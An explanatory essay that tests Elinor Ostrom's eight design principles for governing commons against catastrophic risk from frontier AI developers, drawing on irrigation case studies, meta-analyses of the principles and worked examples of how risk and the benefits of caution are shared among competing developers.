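# Do Ostrom's design principles for governing commons fit catastrophic risk from frontier AI?

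## What are Ostrom's design principles, and what evidence supports them?

The design principles for governing commons are eight institutional features that the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom set out in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She drew them from villages and irrigation communities that had shared pastures, forests and canals for generations, in some cases for more than five hundred years, without ruining them. In 2009 she shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for her studies of how people govern commons. Other researchers have since looked for the eight features in forests, fisheries and irrigation systems around the world.

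A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though legal definitions vary. Several developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for (helping to make biological weapons, for instance) and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI will cause or enable harm on the scale of mass death, or a lasting loss of human control. Developers compete, so one that slows down to be careful bears the loss itself, while everyone benefits from the added safety. The theory of the commons starts with a herder in a somewhat similar position on a crowded pasture.

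### The tragedy of the commons and Ostrom's reply

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the gain but shares the damage from the extra grazing with the other herdsmen, so he gains more than he loses and keeps adding animals. The others reason the same way, and the pasture fails. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

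Ostrom presented the argument as a game between two herders on a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals. If both keep to half that number, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many as they like, each earns nothing. If only one holds back, he loses 1 unit and the other earns 11. Overgrazing pays one unit more whatever the other herder does, so both overgraze and earn nothing. A common remedy was an outside authority that fines overgrazers. A fine of 2 units solves the problem if the authority sees everything and costs nothing to run. Ostrom then let the authority make mistakes. Suppose it fines an overgrazer with probability *y* and wrongly fines a restrained herder with probability *x*. Restraint now pays more only if 10 − 2*x* is greater than 11 − 2*y*, so *y* must exceed *x* by more than one half. If the authority catches 70 per cent of overgrazers but also fines 30 per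 cent of restrained herders, both herders still overgraze.

Her larger objection was that people took the model for a description of every shared resource. Herders can often change the rules of their situation, unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, whom the district attorney has locked up. An open-access resource, which anyone may use without limit, therefore differs from common property, where a known group holds the rights and sets the terms of use. Confusing the two did damage in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, where governments nationalised forests that villages had regulated themselves, then hired too few foresters to enforce the new rules. In some countries the badly paid foresters also took bribes. As a result, limited-access forests became open-access ones. Hardin later used narrower wording in an encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, where he wrote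 that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin. This allows that a managed commons might avoid ruin, so the remaining dispute is about when users can manage it themselves.

Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fishing grounds and canals. It is hard, though not impossible, to keep people from using such a resource, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Economists call the second property subtractability. It applies to the units people withdraw, such as fish or water, and Ostrom called the people who withdraw them appropriators. The fishing ground or canal itself serves many people at once, and all of them benefit from its upkeep whether or not they help. A public good such as a weather forecast is also hard to withhold from people, but one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else.

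Ostrom studied only small, renewable resources, each within a single country and used by 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on it for income. The users could seriously harm one another but could not do major harm to outsiders, which excluded one-sided pollution problems. In the long-lasting cases, populations were stable, people expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, and they did not differ greatly in wealth, knowledge or ethnicity. Frontier AI companies fit few of these descriptions, so we cannot assume that her findings apply to them.

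### The eight principles

The working rules differed greatly from place to place. Japanese villages gave forest rights to households, while Spanish irrigation communities attached water rights to plots of land or sold them by the hour. The long-lasting institutions shared more general features, which Ostrom described in eight principles. She called the list "quite speculative" and was unwilling to claim that every principle was necessary.

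1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. People who hold back then have some assurance that outsiders will not take what they have saved. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a stranger who bought land gained no right to the common pasture by doing so.

2. Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions. Limits on when, where and how much people take match the particular resource, and those who take more also pay or work more. Such rules protect the resource and strike users as fair. A Törbel rule of 1517 let no citizen send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter.

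3. A say in the rules. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. They see daily how the rules perform and can correct a bad one before it does much harm.

4. Accountable monitors. Those who check the resource and the conduct of its users are either users themselves or answer to the users. A monitor who would suffer from cheating, or whom the users can dismiss, has good reason to look hard.

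5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the breach. A light fine brings a usually honest person back into line without causing resentment, and heavier penalties, up to banishment, await those who persist.

6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. Even a rule that each irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canals leaves room for argument. Does a child count? Is four hours a day? If nobody settles such questions, people who send their strongest worker begin to feel like dupes and stop.

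7. The right to organise. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Without that recognition, anyone who dislikes a local rule can ask a higher authority to overturn it.

8. Nested enterprises, for resources that form part of larger systems. Small bodies work inside larger ones, and each deals with problems of its own size. Farmers on a side channel face different difficulties from those that arise at the main dam, and rules at one level alone leave gaps at the other.

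Several of the principles depend on one another. Ostrom took the idea of quasi-voluntary compliance from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had used it to explain why people pay taxes. Taxpayers choose to pay, even when nobody is directly forcing them, as long as they believe that others are paying and that evaders risk punishment. Users of a commons similarly promise to keep the rules, except in a dire emergency, if the others do. To keep that promise sensibly, they need to know what the others are doing. This is why they monitor one another, though theorists had expected them to leave the work to somebody else. When a monitor catches an offender, the small fine stops that theft and reassures everybody that cheats get caught. In every long-lasting case Ostrom described, people put time or money into monitoring and punishment rather than relying on reputation and shared norms alone.

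### The irrigators of Valencia

Near the Spanish city of Valencia, eight main canals carry water from the Turia River to about 16,000 hectares of farmland. Most of the farms are smaller than one hectare. Rain is scarce and the river has a history of drought and flood, so farmers have long had reason to fight over water. In May 1435, 84 irrigators from two of the canals met in a monastery to approve written rules, many of which were already customary. Farmers in the region have met to revise their rules and choose their officials for at least 550 years.

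Water rights belong to particular plots of land, and each plot's share is proportional to its size. When the river is low, as it usually is, water passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. A farmer may take all the water his crops need when his turn comes, but he may not waste any, and if his gate is closed when the water arrives, he must wait for the next round. In a severe drought, officials instead give priority to the crops in greatest need. Ostrom pointed out that monitoring takes almost no extra effort under this rotation. The next farmer in line is already waiting by the canal, eager for his turn, and neither he nor the farmer taking water can cheat without the other seeing. Hired ditch-riders also patrol. They work for the canal's chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land on the canal and is elected by its farmers.

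Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The syndics of seven canals sit as judges, but the syndic of the canal in dispute steps aside. The court hears cases without lawyers, in front of a crowd, and decides at once. When low water affects all the canals, the same syndics meet as a coordinating committee, so each canal's own body works within a larger body for the river. No outside authority takes part in daily enforcement.

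Detailed records of fines survive from Castellón, an irrigation system with nearly the same structure. Officials there imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the charges and farmers the rest. About 42 per cent of the charges, or roughly 200 a year, were for trying to get water illegally. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, so the recorded thefts amounted to 0.8 per cent of 25,000 opportunities. Guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true rate was four times as high, nearly everyone was keeping the rules nearly all the time. The fines were a few pennies at most, and two-thirds of the people fined in a given year did not appear in the records again.

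Very light punishment could work in Castellón because monitoring was very close, the same families met every season, and one stolen turn of water ruined part of the neighbours' crop without endangering their lives.

### Testing the principles across many cases

Studying a few successful commons cannot show whether failed ones lacked the same features. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, therefore gathered 91 studies that had explicitly or implicitly evaluated the principles since Ostrom's book appeared. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Studies with field evidence were mostly favourable, while the nine purely theoretical ones averaged 2.33.

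The more informative part of the review covers 77 cases, each a particular place where one or more communities managed a resource. Cox and colleagues counted a case as a success if the author who described it reported successful long-term environmental management, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown of collective action and management. They left the outcome blank if the author was ambiguous or described mixed results. They used the same method to record whether each principle was present, and split three of the principles into two parts each. The counts below come from their results.

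| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Supportive cases for each unsupportive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 5.3 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 2.2 |
| Rules suited to local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 5.0 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Users' say in the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 2.8 |
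| Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 3.8 |
| Monitors accountable to users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 2.3 |
| Dispute resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 3.2 |
| Right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 2.2 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 2.0 |

In the last column, a supportive case is one that succeeded with the condition or failed without it. Accountable monitors have the strongest support by this measure: 27 of the 28 cases with them succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 without them. Simply having monitors made less difference, and the review's comparison of two Nepalese forests suggests why. In one forest, households paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, users had no part in supervising them, and people were starting to take too much timber.

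Graduated sanctions have more modest support. Of the 20 cases with them, 13 succeeded, compared with 4 of the 16 without them. This is weaker evidence for gradation than it seems, because a community without graduated sanctions could have punished everyone harshly or punished nobody, and the count does not separate the two. Enforcement also matters. Cox and colleagues describe three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had graduated penalties on paper, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well.

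Nested enterprises have the weakest support and are the only condition to miss the usual 5 per cent standard. If nesting and success were unrelated, a split at least as uneven as the observed one would still occur about 6.5 per cent of the time (p = 0.065). Only 11 of the cases with usable information lacked nesting, so the test could easily miss a real effect. Clear boundaries around the resource barely meet the 5 per cent standard (p = 0.049), which is weak support given that the researchers ran eleven such tests.

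### What this evidence cannot show

These cases weren't chosen at random. Ostrom picked hers because they were informative about how self-government works, and the later studies cover places that field researchers found interesting enough to write about. Many of the cases also lack needed information, so only 22 of the 77 could be used to test proportional benefits, and 36 to test graduated sanctions. If researchers are more likely to mention a good monitoring system when the forest is thriving, the link between monitoring and success will look stronger than it is.

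The condition of a resource can also affect whether people hire guards. Cox and colleagues report one study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition than forests without them, because villagers had hired guards when their forests were failing. Other studies, of forests in Kumaon in the Himalaya and of 48 irrigation systems in southern India, found that guards were associated with better forests and more cooperation. Simply comparing guards with outcomes can't show whether the guards helped, and counting safety inspectors in a dangerous industry would have the same problem.

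Some critics think that the principles result from more basic conditions. Singleton and Taylor, whose argument the review discusses, held that the successful groups were communities of mutually vulnerable people, and that this vulnerability explains why they could set up such institutions. Others point to trust, or to how much people depend on the resource; cooperation often weakens when new markets give users another way to earn a living. Cox and colleagues accepted that the list is incomplete and recommended treating the principles as making success more likely, not certain. That seems right, and it also means that copying the institutions without these underlying conditions might achieve little.

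A table that assesses the principles one at a time doesn't show how they work together, or whether one works without the rest. SESMAD's *CBNRM design principles*, an entry in a database of theories about people and ecosystems, describes them as semi-independent theories that nobody has combined into a single causal account. This is a little harsh on Ostrom, whose account of conditional promises connects boundaries, suitable rules, participation, monitoring and sanctions, but it is true of the complete list.

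Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, examined combinations of principles. They recoded 69 of the earlier cases, all of them forests, fisheries or irrigation systems, and used a stricter definition of success: the resource had not deteriorated, and its users had no serious problems of conflict or trust. Of these cases, 39 succeeded and 30 failed. With the principles split into eleven parts, successful cases had 8.7 of them on average and unsuccessful ones 4.3. No single part was enough to produce success. In all three kinds of resource, successes differed most clearly from failures in how well the rules fit local conditions and how well what people took out matched what they put in.

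The number of principles present predicted outcomes well, though not perfectly. Among cases with ten or eleven parts of the principles, all the fisheries succeeded, as did 86 per cent of the irrigation systems and 83 per cent of the forests. Among cases with fewer than six, none of the fisheries succeeded, compared with 30 per cent of the irrigation systems and 20 per cent of the forests. However, only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information. Baggio and colleagues also coded some cases differently from the earlier team, which shows how much judgement is involved in deciding whether a principle is "present".

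They also found that the useful combinations varied with the resource. Accountable monitors mattered in forests and irrigation systems but seemed to matter much less in fisheries, where clear limits on who may fish were more important. The fishery result is shaky, since information on accountable monitors was missing for 13 of the 20 fisheries. Still, it makes sense, because monitoring relies on people seeing what their neighbours do, which is easier along a canal than on the open sea.

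### What it would mean for a principle to fit frontier AI

Whether a principle fits frontier AI depends on whether AI developers already have a counterpart to it and, if not, whether they or governments could create one. It also depends on whether the counterpart would work for the same reason as the original, which is harder to judge. In the case of monitoring, a company can employ people to test its models, and a legislature can require it to admit outside inspectors. These people would do the job of Valencia's ditch-riders only if they could recognise a breach and answered to somebody whom the breach would hurt.

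The same reasoning applies to penalties, and one of Ostrom's cases shows that a community's needs can change with the stakes. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, farmers were tempted to break the dikes and take water illegally. A single break could do so much harm that the village could not tolerate even a few, and a modest fine the next morning would have come too late to prevent the damage. All the adult men, including the guards, who were as tempted as anyone, patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over.

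## Is catastrophic AI risk a common-pool resource, a public good or a shared bad?

The irrigators of Valencia and Shiwa were protecting water, which a neighbour could take and use up. It is less obvious what AI developers would be protecting, or whether anyone can use it up. Economists sort goods into four kinds by the two properties that define a common-pool resource, difficulty of exclusion and subtractability. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the public good is a helpful way to think about advanced AI. In its international examples of the four kinds, a cross-border oil reserve is a private good, and a satellite network is a club good, which members share without using it up. Ocean fish are a common-pool resource, and a low risk of world war is a public good.

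People have proposed, or could propose, several things as the "commons" of AI safety. They belong in different parts of the table.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves no less for others |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to exclude people | Private good: computing power | Club good: safety knowledge that a company keeps secret |
| Hard to exclude people | Common-pool resource: a tolerable total of risk, if somebody sets one | Public good: published safety knowledge; protection from catastrophe |

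A shared bad, such as air pollution, has the same two properties as a public good, but people would rather not have it. The risk of an AI catastrophe is a shared bad, and protection from catastrophe is the absence of that risk.

### Computing power, knowledge and protection

Computing power is the easiest to classify. A chip that is training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time, and its owner can refuse to let anyone else use it. Blomquist and colleagues describe computing infrastructure, research funding and specialist talent as both rivalrous and excludable, which makes them private goods. If a government buys chips and shares them among universities, the owner changes but the chips are still as easy to withhold.

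Safety knowledge is different, because a method for catching a model that deceives its testers works as well in ten companies as in one. Blomquist and colleagues therefore think knowledge from safety research often has clear public-good characteristics. Patents and secrecy can temporarily make it a club good. Some of it also wears out with use. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, lose their value once developers train models on the test questions. A test for dangerous capabilities could be spoiled in the same way, so each careless use would make it less useful to everyone else.

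Protection from catastrophe fits the definition of a public good almost perfectly. Nobody can protect Lima from a worldwide disaster while leaving Lagos exposed, and Lima's safety takes nothing from Lagos. In a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) objected that Barrett had stretched the idea of a public good to cover human rights and bans on genetic enhancement. For Anomaly, the idea appeals because everyone can recognise certain outcomes as beneficial, whatever their moral views. People can easily agree that avoiding mass death is beneficial, but less easily agree about "AI safety" in the wide sense that Blomquist and colleagues use, which includes bias and privacy, because they disagree about what counts as fair.

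Whether we call something a public good or a shared bad can affect who pays, though it doesn't change the arithmetic. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett observed that states collect taxes to pay for public goods but order industries to reduce pollution, usually without compensating them. Treating protection from AI as a public good that society has failed to buy therefore suggests public money for safety research, while treating the risk as a shared bad that developers produce suggests making them produce less of it. "Shared bad" seems more accurate for the risk itself, because most of it would not exist without the developers' work, but "public good" suits the knowledge needed to reduce it.

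### Can developers use up a tolerable amount of risk?

The best argument for treating catastrophic risk as a common-pool resource is that AI developers may share a limit on how much risk society will accept. The atmosphere can take only so much carbon dioxide before the climate becomes dangerous, so one country's emissions leave less room for everyone else's. Blomquist and colleagues quote a sociology book's claim that rich nations have used more than three times "their share of the atmosphere", measured by what people can safely emit. Suppose, similarly, that a society will accept a 5% chance of catastrophe a year from all AI developers together. A developer that carries a 1% risk has used about a fifth of the allowance. Much as in Hardin's pasture, newcomers are hard to keep out, and each developer gains by using more, since careful testing costs money and delays products.

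However, the allowance exists only if somebody sets and enforces it. A fish that one boat has caught is unavailable to the next boat, with or without a legal limit. When one developer takes a 1% risk of catastrophe, another can still take 1%, or 10%. The first developer's risk makes everybody less safe, as a shared bad does, but it doesn't use up anything the second developer needs. A government could create a common-pool resource by capping the total risk, much as a cap on emissions makes room in the atmosphere scarce. If it then issued enforceable licences for shares of the total, each share would be closer to a private good.

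Even with a cap, the units of risk would be hard to measure. The officials of Valencia could see the water in a canal, but nobody can directly observe how much risk a developer creates in a year. Users also have little guidance on how much to hold back when they don't know where the limit is, as in experimental threshold games.

The argument from a limit also assumes that the developers' risks add up, which they may not. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms whose capabilities are measured against a threshold that safety progress raises at a steady rate. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but once the leader passes it, the chance of disaster tends to rise with the leader's distance above it. The room below the threshold resembles a renewable resource, because safety work keeps adding to it. But a second firm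 that catches up with the first uses none of that room and adds no danger in the model, unlike a second herd on a shared pasture, which eats more of the grass.

A tolerable total amount of risk is a common-pool resource only if the total is capped, and only to the extent that each developer adds a separate danger. An industry's reputation is probably a better example of a common-pool resource, since one company's accident can use up public trust that its competitors also depend on.

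### Five developers and the rewards of caution

Suppose that five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that these risks are independent. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so the total risk is 4.9%. If one developer halves its risk to 0.5%, the total falls to 4.4%, but if it lets its risk rise to 10%, the total becomes 13.5%.

By halving its own risk, the cautious developer lowers the total annual risk by 0.48 percentage points. Let *L* be the loss a catastrophe would cause, and *s* the developer's share of that loss. The expected loss falls by 0.0048 × *L* a year for everyone together, and by *s* × 0.0048 × *L* for the developer. The developer therefore bears the whole cost of its caution but gets only the fraction *s* of the benefit. On a pasture where overgrazing harms five herders equally and affects nobody else, *s* is one fifth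 for each herder.

For an AI developer, *s* is far smaller. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy $100 trillion of value, including the developer's entire $1 trillion worth. If halving the risk is worth $480 billion a year to the world, it is worth $4.8 billion to the developer, which gets 1% of the benefit. If the necessary precautions cost $50 billion a year, the world would gain almost ten times that amount, but the developer would gain less than a tenth of it. The share is even smaller when counting lives, since a developer with 5,000 employees has less than one-millionth of the world's population.

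Ostrom's communities mostly escaped a further difficulty, which is that the parties to an agreement may bear only part of the damage. All the damage five herders do falls on them, so a perfect agreement among them takes all of it into account. In the example, five developers worth $1 trillion each would together gain $24 billion a year from precautions that cost $50 billion. They would reject the precautions even if they trusted one another completely, because their agreement would leave out 95% of the loss.

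Fudenberg and Koh assume that the only loss a firm considers in a disaster is its own future profits, but they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the harm to society. Some developers may do so.

Developers have a strong selfish reason to worry about a reckless competitor. If one developer's risk rises from 1% to 10%, the total risk rises by 8.6 percentage points. Each of the other four then loses an average of about $86 billion a year, far more than the $4.8 billion it would gain by halving its own risk. A developer might therefore pay to have its rivals inspected even if it would not pay for its own caution.

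All of this assumes that the companies' risks are independent, which is doubtful when they use similar methods and watch one another closely. If the danger instead depends on the most advanced model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's version, and the five developers are level, a pause by one of them will not lower the danger while the others continue. Only a joint pause works. A developer far ahead of the rest can lower the danger by pausing while safety progress catches up, at least until a rival overtakes it. Fudenberg and Koh also find that self-interested firms will sometimes hold back when the danger is high enough. Real developers probably face both kinds of risk. A stolen model or a careless release is one company's own failure, while the race to build more capable systems affects the danger for all of them.

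### Whose effort counts?

In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett classified global public goods by whose effort decides how much of the good the world gets. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduced his table and applied part of it to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). The last column below combines suggestions from AI Impacts and from Blomquist and colleagues with the five-developer example.

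| What decides supply | Example outside AI | Is an agreement hard to enforce? | Part of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Limiting climate change | Yes | Reducing many separate risks; developing shared safety standards |
| The weakest effort | Eradicating a disease | Usually | Basic safeguards and monitoring wherever people build or use AI |
| The single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Not normally | Discovering a reliable way to control advanced AI |
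| Mutual restraint | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes | Not racing ahead of safety; not seizing AI's benefits for one country |

Barrett's fifth type, coordination, covers goods such as common technical standards. Once enough participants adopt a standard, the rest have good reason to follow, so enforcement is rarely a problem.

AI Impacts classed the technical problem of controlling superintelligence as one that a single best effort can solve. Deflecting an asteroid is a similar problem, since one country can do it for everyone and may well do so for its own sake. Even then, Anomaly points out, each government would rather that another capable country paid. But deflecting an asteroid protects everyone at once, whereas a method for controlling AI protects people only if developers use it. If the method is expensive or makes a product worse, some developer will be tempted to leave it out. A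 single best effort can therefore discover the method, but protection depends on whether even the least careful developer adopts it. AI Impacts accepted part of this, since it expected governments to make a substantial attempt at the technical problem only if they were not racing one another.

The same danger can move from one type to another as circumstances change. When five developers each carry a 1% risk, each one's effort counts equally and safety depends on their combined effort. If one developer's risk rises to 10%, the total risk is 13.5%. Eliminating the other four developers' risks would lower the total only to 10%, while returning the reckless developer's risk to 1% would lower it to 4.9%. Safety then depends mainly on the weakest effort. If the danger depends on the most advanced model instead, the problem is mutual restraint among the leaders, and a developer well behind them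 makes little difference until it catches up.

Two goods of the same type can differ in how well people supply them. Protecting the ozone layer and limiting climate change both depend on total effort, but ozone protection went much better. Anomaly reports that Barrett credited the design of the treaties. The Montreal Protocol on ozone imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed outside once enough others had joined, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate applied only to 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others free to do nothing. Anomaly thought this explanation incomplete, because the chemicals that damage the ozone layer had cheap and effective substitutes and fossil fuels did not. How much developers lose through restraint would matter for AI as well. Rules that require a few more weeks of testing resemble the ozone case, while a long pause that drives away developers' customers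 resembles the climate case.

Who has authority over the developers also matters. A state can compel companies on its own territory, but, as Barrett explained in his 2006 chapter, no world government can compel states, so agreements between states have to give their members reasons to comply. Five developers in one country are therefore easier to govern than five in rival countries, even if they pose identical risks.

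### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues thought that markets would supply too little safety because, as in the five-developer example, a company pays for its precautions but cannot capture most of the benefit. They hoped that the idea of a global public good could justify public investment and international coordination, but they proposed a research programme, not particular policies. They also identified three difficulties.

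A serious problem with calling AI safety a public good is that if safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may escape theirs. Eight billion people would benefit from lower risk, for example, even if only five organisations could directly provide it. Describing the risk as a shared bad partly avoids this problem, because other people can name those who produce it.

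Another difficulty is that safety research often advances capabilities too. Better methods for understanding what happens inside a model can help people both supervise it and build more powerful systems. Blomquist and colleagues think some safety work can be separated from capability work fairly cleanly, such as testing protocols, incident response procedures and shutdown mechanisms. Research on making advanced systems pursue the goals their designers intend is harder to separate. An irrigator could teach his neighbours to mend a sluice gate without making them better at stealing water, but a developer that publishes its safety research may help its competitors move faster.

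The third difficulty is that safety requirements might slow poorer countries' access to AI and the economic growth it could bring. These countries raised similar objections in climate negotiations, which led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the United Nations climate convention. For catastrophic AI risk, the objection is stronger against rules that burden every user of AI than against rules for the handful of frontier developers, few of which are in poor countries.

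Public goods are only one case in which private and common interests diverge. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, distinguish situations in which acting in one's own interest also serves the group from situations in which it doesn't. In a summary with the same title (2021), de Neufville gives common AI platforms as an example of the first and competitive races as an example of the second. Races can bring useful technology sooner, but they become dangerous when the wish to win conflicts with the general interest in safety. De Neufville also asks, as Barrett did, whether success depends mainly on one actor or on many.

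On this account, developers face several problems. Agreeing on a common format for incident reports is mostly a coordination problem, since each developer gains if the others use the same one. Paying for precautions that mainly protect strangers is a harder problem. De Neufville and Baum considered government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by communities, and expected no single solution to handle every problem. Ostrom's principles describe how self-organisation succeeds. In the five-developer example, self-organisation could deal with the 5% of the loss that falls on the developers, but someone else would have to represent the people who bear the other 95%.

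### The ingredients of AI as a commons

Garrido-Merchán applies Ostrom more directly than any of these authors, but to a different problem. He divides AI into five layers (data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy) and asks how communities could govern each under their own rules. His examples include BLOOM, a large language model that an open scientific collaboration built on a public supercomputer, and groups of hospitals that train a model together without sharing patient records. He then compares these arrangements with Ostrom's eight principles. Graduated sanctions are the least developed. For instance, a group of hospitals has no penalty short of exclusion for a member that contributes corrupted updates to the shared model.

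His case depends on each layer being subtractable in some respect, even if people can copy its contents freely. This is clearly true of energy and computing power. For data, he argues that copying a dataset takes nothing from anyone, but that cleaning, documenting and hosting it use up labour and equipment. This test is lenient, because a weather forecast, a standard example of a public good, also needs people to maintain the instruments and so would count as a commons too. His examples do show that shared resources need upkeep and that some users will leave the work to others.

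The larger difference is that Garrido-Merchán does not include catastrophe among the failures he worries about. His concerns are companies that call their models open while keeping control of everything needed to build them, the shortage of computing power, free-riding, energy use and the burden of collective decision-making. A cooperative could share its data fairly, welcome new members and settle its disputes cheaply, and still train a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon. Wider access to computing power might even raise the total risk by adding a sixth developer to the five. His work gives good reason to think that Ostrom's principles apply to the ingredients of AI, but he barely discusses their use against catastrophic risk.

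### Which principles need a resource that runs out?

Barrett (1999) observed that international public goods problems and commons problems both resemble the prisoner's dilemma in their simplest forms. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett 2016) describes circumstances in which rational players bring about a disaster that they all want to avoid and could avoid. Neither kind of failure requires anyone to use up a resource, so principles that make promises of restraint believable should also be useful against a shared bad.

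Six of Ostrom's design principles require a collective action problem, but not a resource that runs out. The irrigators she studied provide some evidence for this. They had to clean the canals as well as share the water. A farmer who stayed at home on cleaning day took nobody's water, but the others still had to notice his absence, penalise it and settle any dispute about it. Monitoring, graduated sanctions and dispute resolution all apply to that kind of shirking, as do a say in the rules, the right to organise and nested enterprises.

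Without subtractability, developers have less reason to monitor each other. A developer that skips a safety test takes nothing from its competitors as definite as a Valencian farmer's turn at the water. They may still watch it, because it might win their customers or, like the developer with the 10% risk, endanger them all. But competition for customers would lead them to watch for faster products at least as keenly as for unsafe ones.

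For catastrophic AI risk, Ostrom's principle of clear boundaries has to apply to those who can create the danger, because one developer outside the agreement can undo the restraint of everyone inside it. The agreement doesn't need to exclude anyone from its benefits, as a village keeps outsiders off its pasture, because protecting one more person from catastrophe takes no protection away from anyone else. A boundary around the resource itself, such as the edge of a forest, has no clear counterpart unless someone sets a limit on total risk.

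Ostrom's second principle, on locally suited rules and proportional benefits, depends on subtractability more than the others do. Both parts rely on units that people withdraw and can count, such as hours of water. For AI, the nearest substitute would be to make each developer's safety obligations grow with the risk it creates, which is reasonable but requires an estimate of that risk. The poor fit matters here because these two parts separated successes from failures most clearly in Baggio and colleagues' comparison.

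## How do the principles fare beyond local commons?

Researchers have applied Ostrom's principles to problems much larger than a village pasture, including climate change, ocean fishing and the risks of new technologies. In *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, McGinnis and Ostrom (1996) argued that similar principles should explain successful cooperation at local and global scales, because many global problems resemble local ones and the people involved face the same basic choice between restraint and overuse.

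### Six features of local commons

*Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) identifies six features that local commons tend to share and that global resources, such as the climate and the oceans, lack. The last column of the table below applies Stern's headings to frontier AI.

| Feature | Local commons | Global resources | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A forest or watershed | The planet | A few companies' work, with possible harm worldwide |
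| Number of users | Tens to a few thousand | Millions or billions | A handful of developers |
| Intention | People set out to extract the resource | Damage is a by-product that few people notice | Danger is a by-product, but developers know about it |
| Who bears the costs | Mostly the users | Largely other people, often far away or not yet born | Almost entirely people outside the companies |
| Culture and institutions | Shared | Varied | Similar among companies in one country, less so between rival countries |
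| Learning from experience | Feasible, because the resource regrows and behaves fairly predictably | Limited, because much of the damage is permanent and there is one planet | Feasible for small failures, but perhaps not for a catastrophe |

Frontier AI's number of users is closer to a village's than to the climate's. The heads of five companies can meet in one room, which makes agreement easier. But Stern's account of climate change gives a reason to think a small group can also organise more easily against an agreement. A fairly small group of large organisations extracts and burns most fossil fuel, and parts of the American coal and oil industries stirred up opposition to climate science to block limits on emissions.

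Frontier AI differs most from a local commons in who bears the harm. In Stern's local cases, the damage stays among the users, which gives them a shared incentive to keep the resource healthy. Developers have a much weaker shared incentive, as the five-developer example showed, so there is less reason to expect them to write good rules for themselves.

### One globe and voluntary treaties

Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999), in *Revisiting the Commons*, thought that the local findings were a useful starting point for global problems, but they expected six difficulties:

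- Larger numbers of participants make it harder to organise, agree on rules and enforce them.
- Cultural diversity, together with conflict between rich and poor countries, makes it harder to find shared interests.
- Global resources affect one another in complicated ways, as the climate and biodiversity do.
- Change is accelerating, so people can rely less on past lessons.
- International rules require unanimous agreement, because each state chooses whether to join a treaty. Some governments can therefore hold out for special privileges.
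- There is only one globe to experiment with. People who ruined a local resource could sometimes move to another.

The number of parties should be less of a problem for an agreement among frontier developers than for one on the climate. Fast change is probably a greater problem for AI, because a rule may be out of date before anyone has seen how well it works. The need for unanimity is an obstacle only to rules between states, since a legislature can bind its own country's developers by majority vote. Having only one globe also removes a protection that local commons had, because one village's failed experiment left the other villages unharmed.

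### Stern's changes to the principles

Stern assessed whether each of the eight principles could help protect global resources and limit technological risks. He rejected clear boundaries as meaningless for something like the atmosphere, although national borders can still mark where each government enforces an agreement. He was doubtful about fitting rules to local conditions, because the planet has too many conditions to specify and no world government to enforce the rules. But he gave one example of a rule that fits a global condition. Because the effects of carbon dioxide are irreversible on a human timescale, some researchers have suggested limiting each emitter's total over about 40 years instead of setting a single-year target. A comparable rule for AI might be strictest about irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which anyone can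 then copy.

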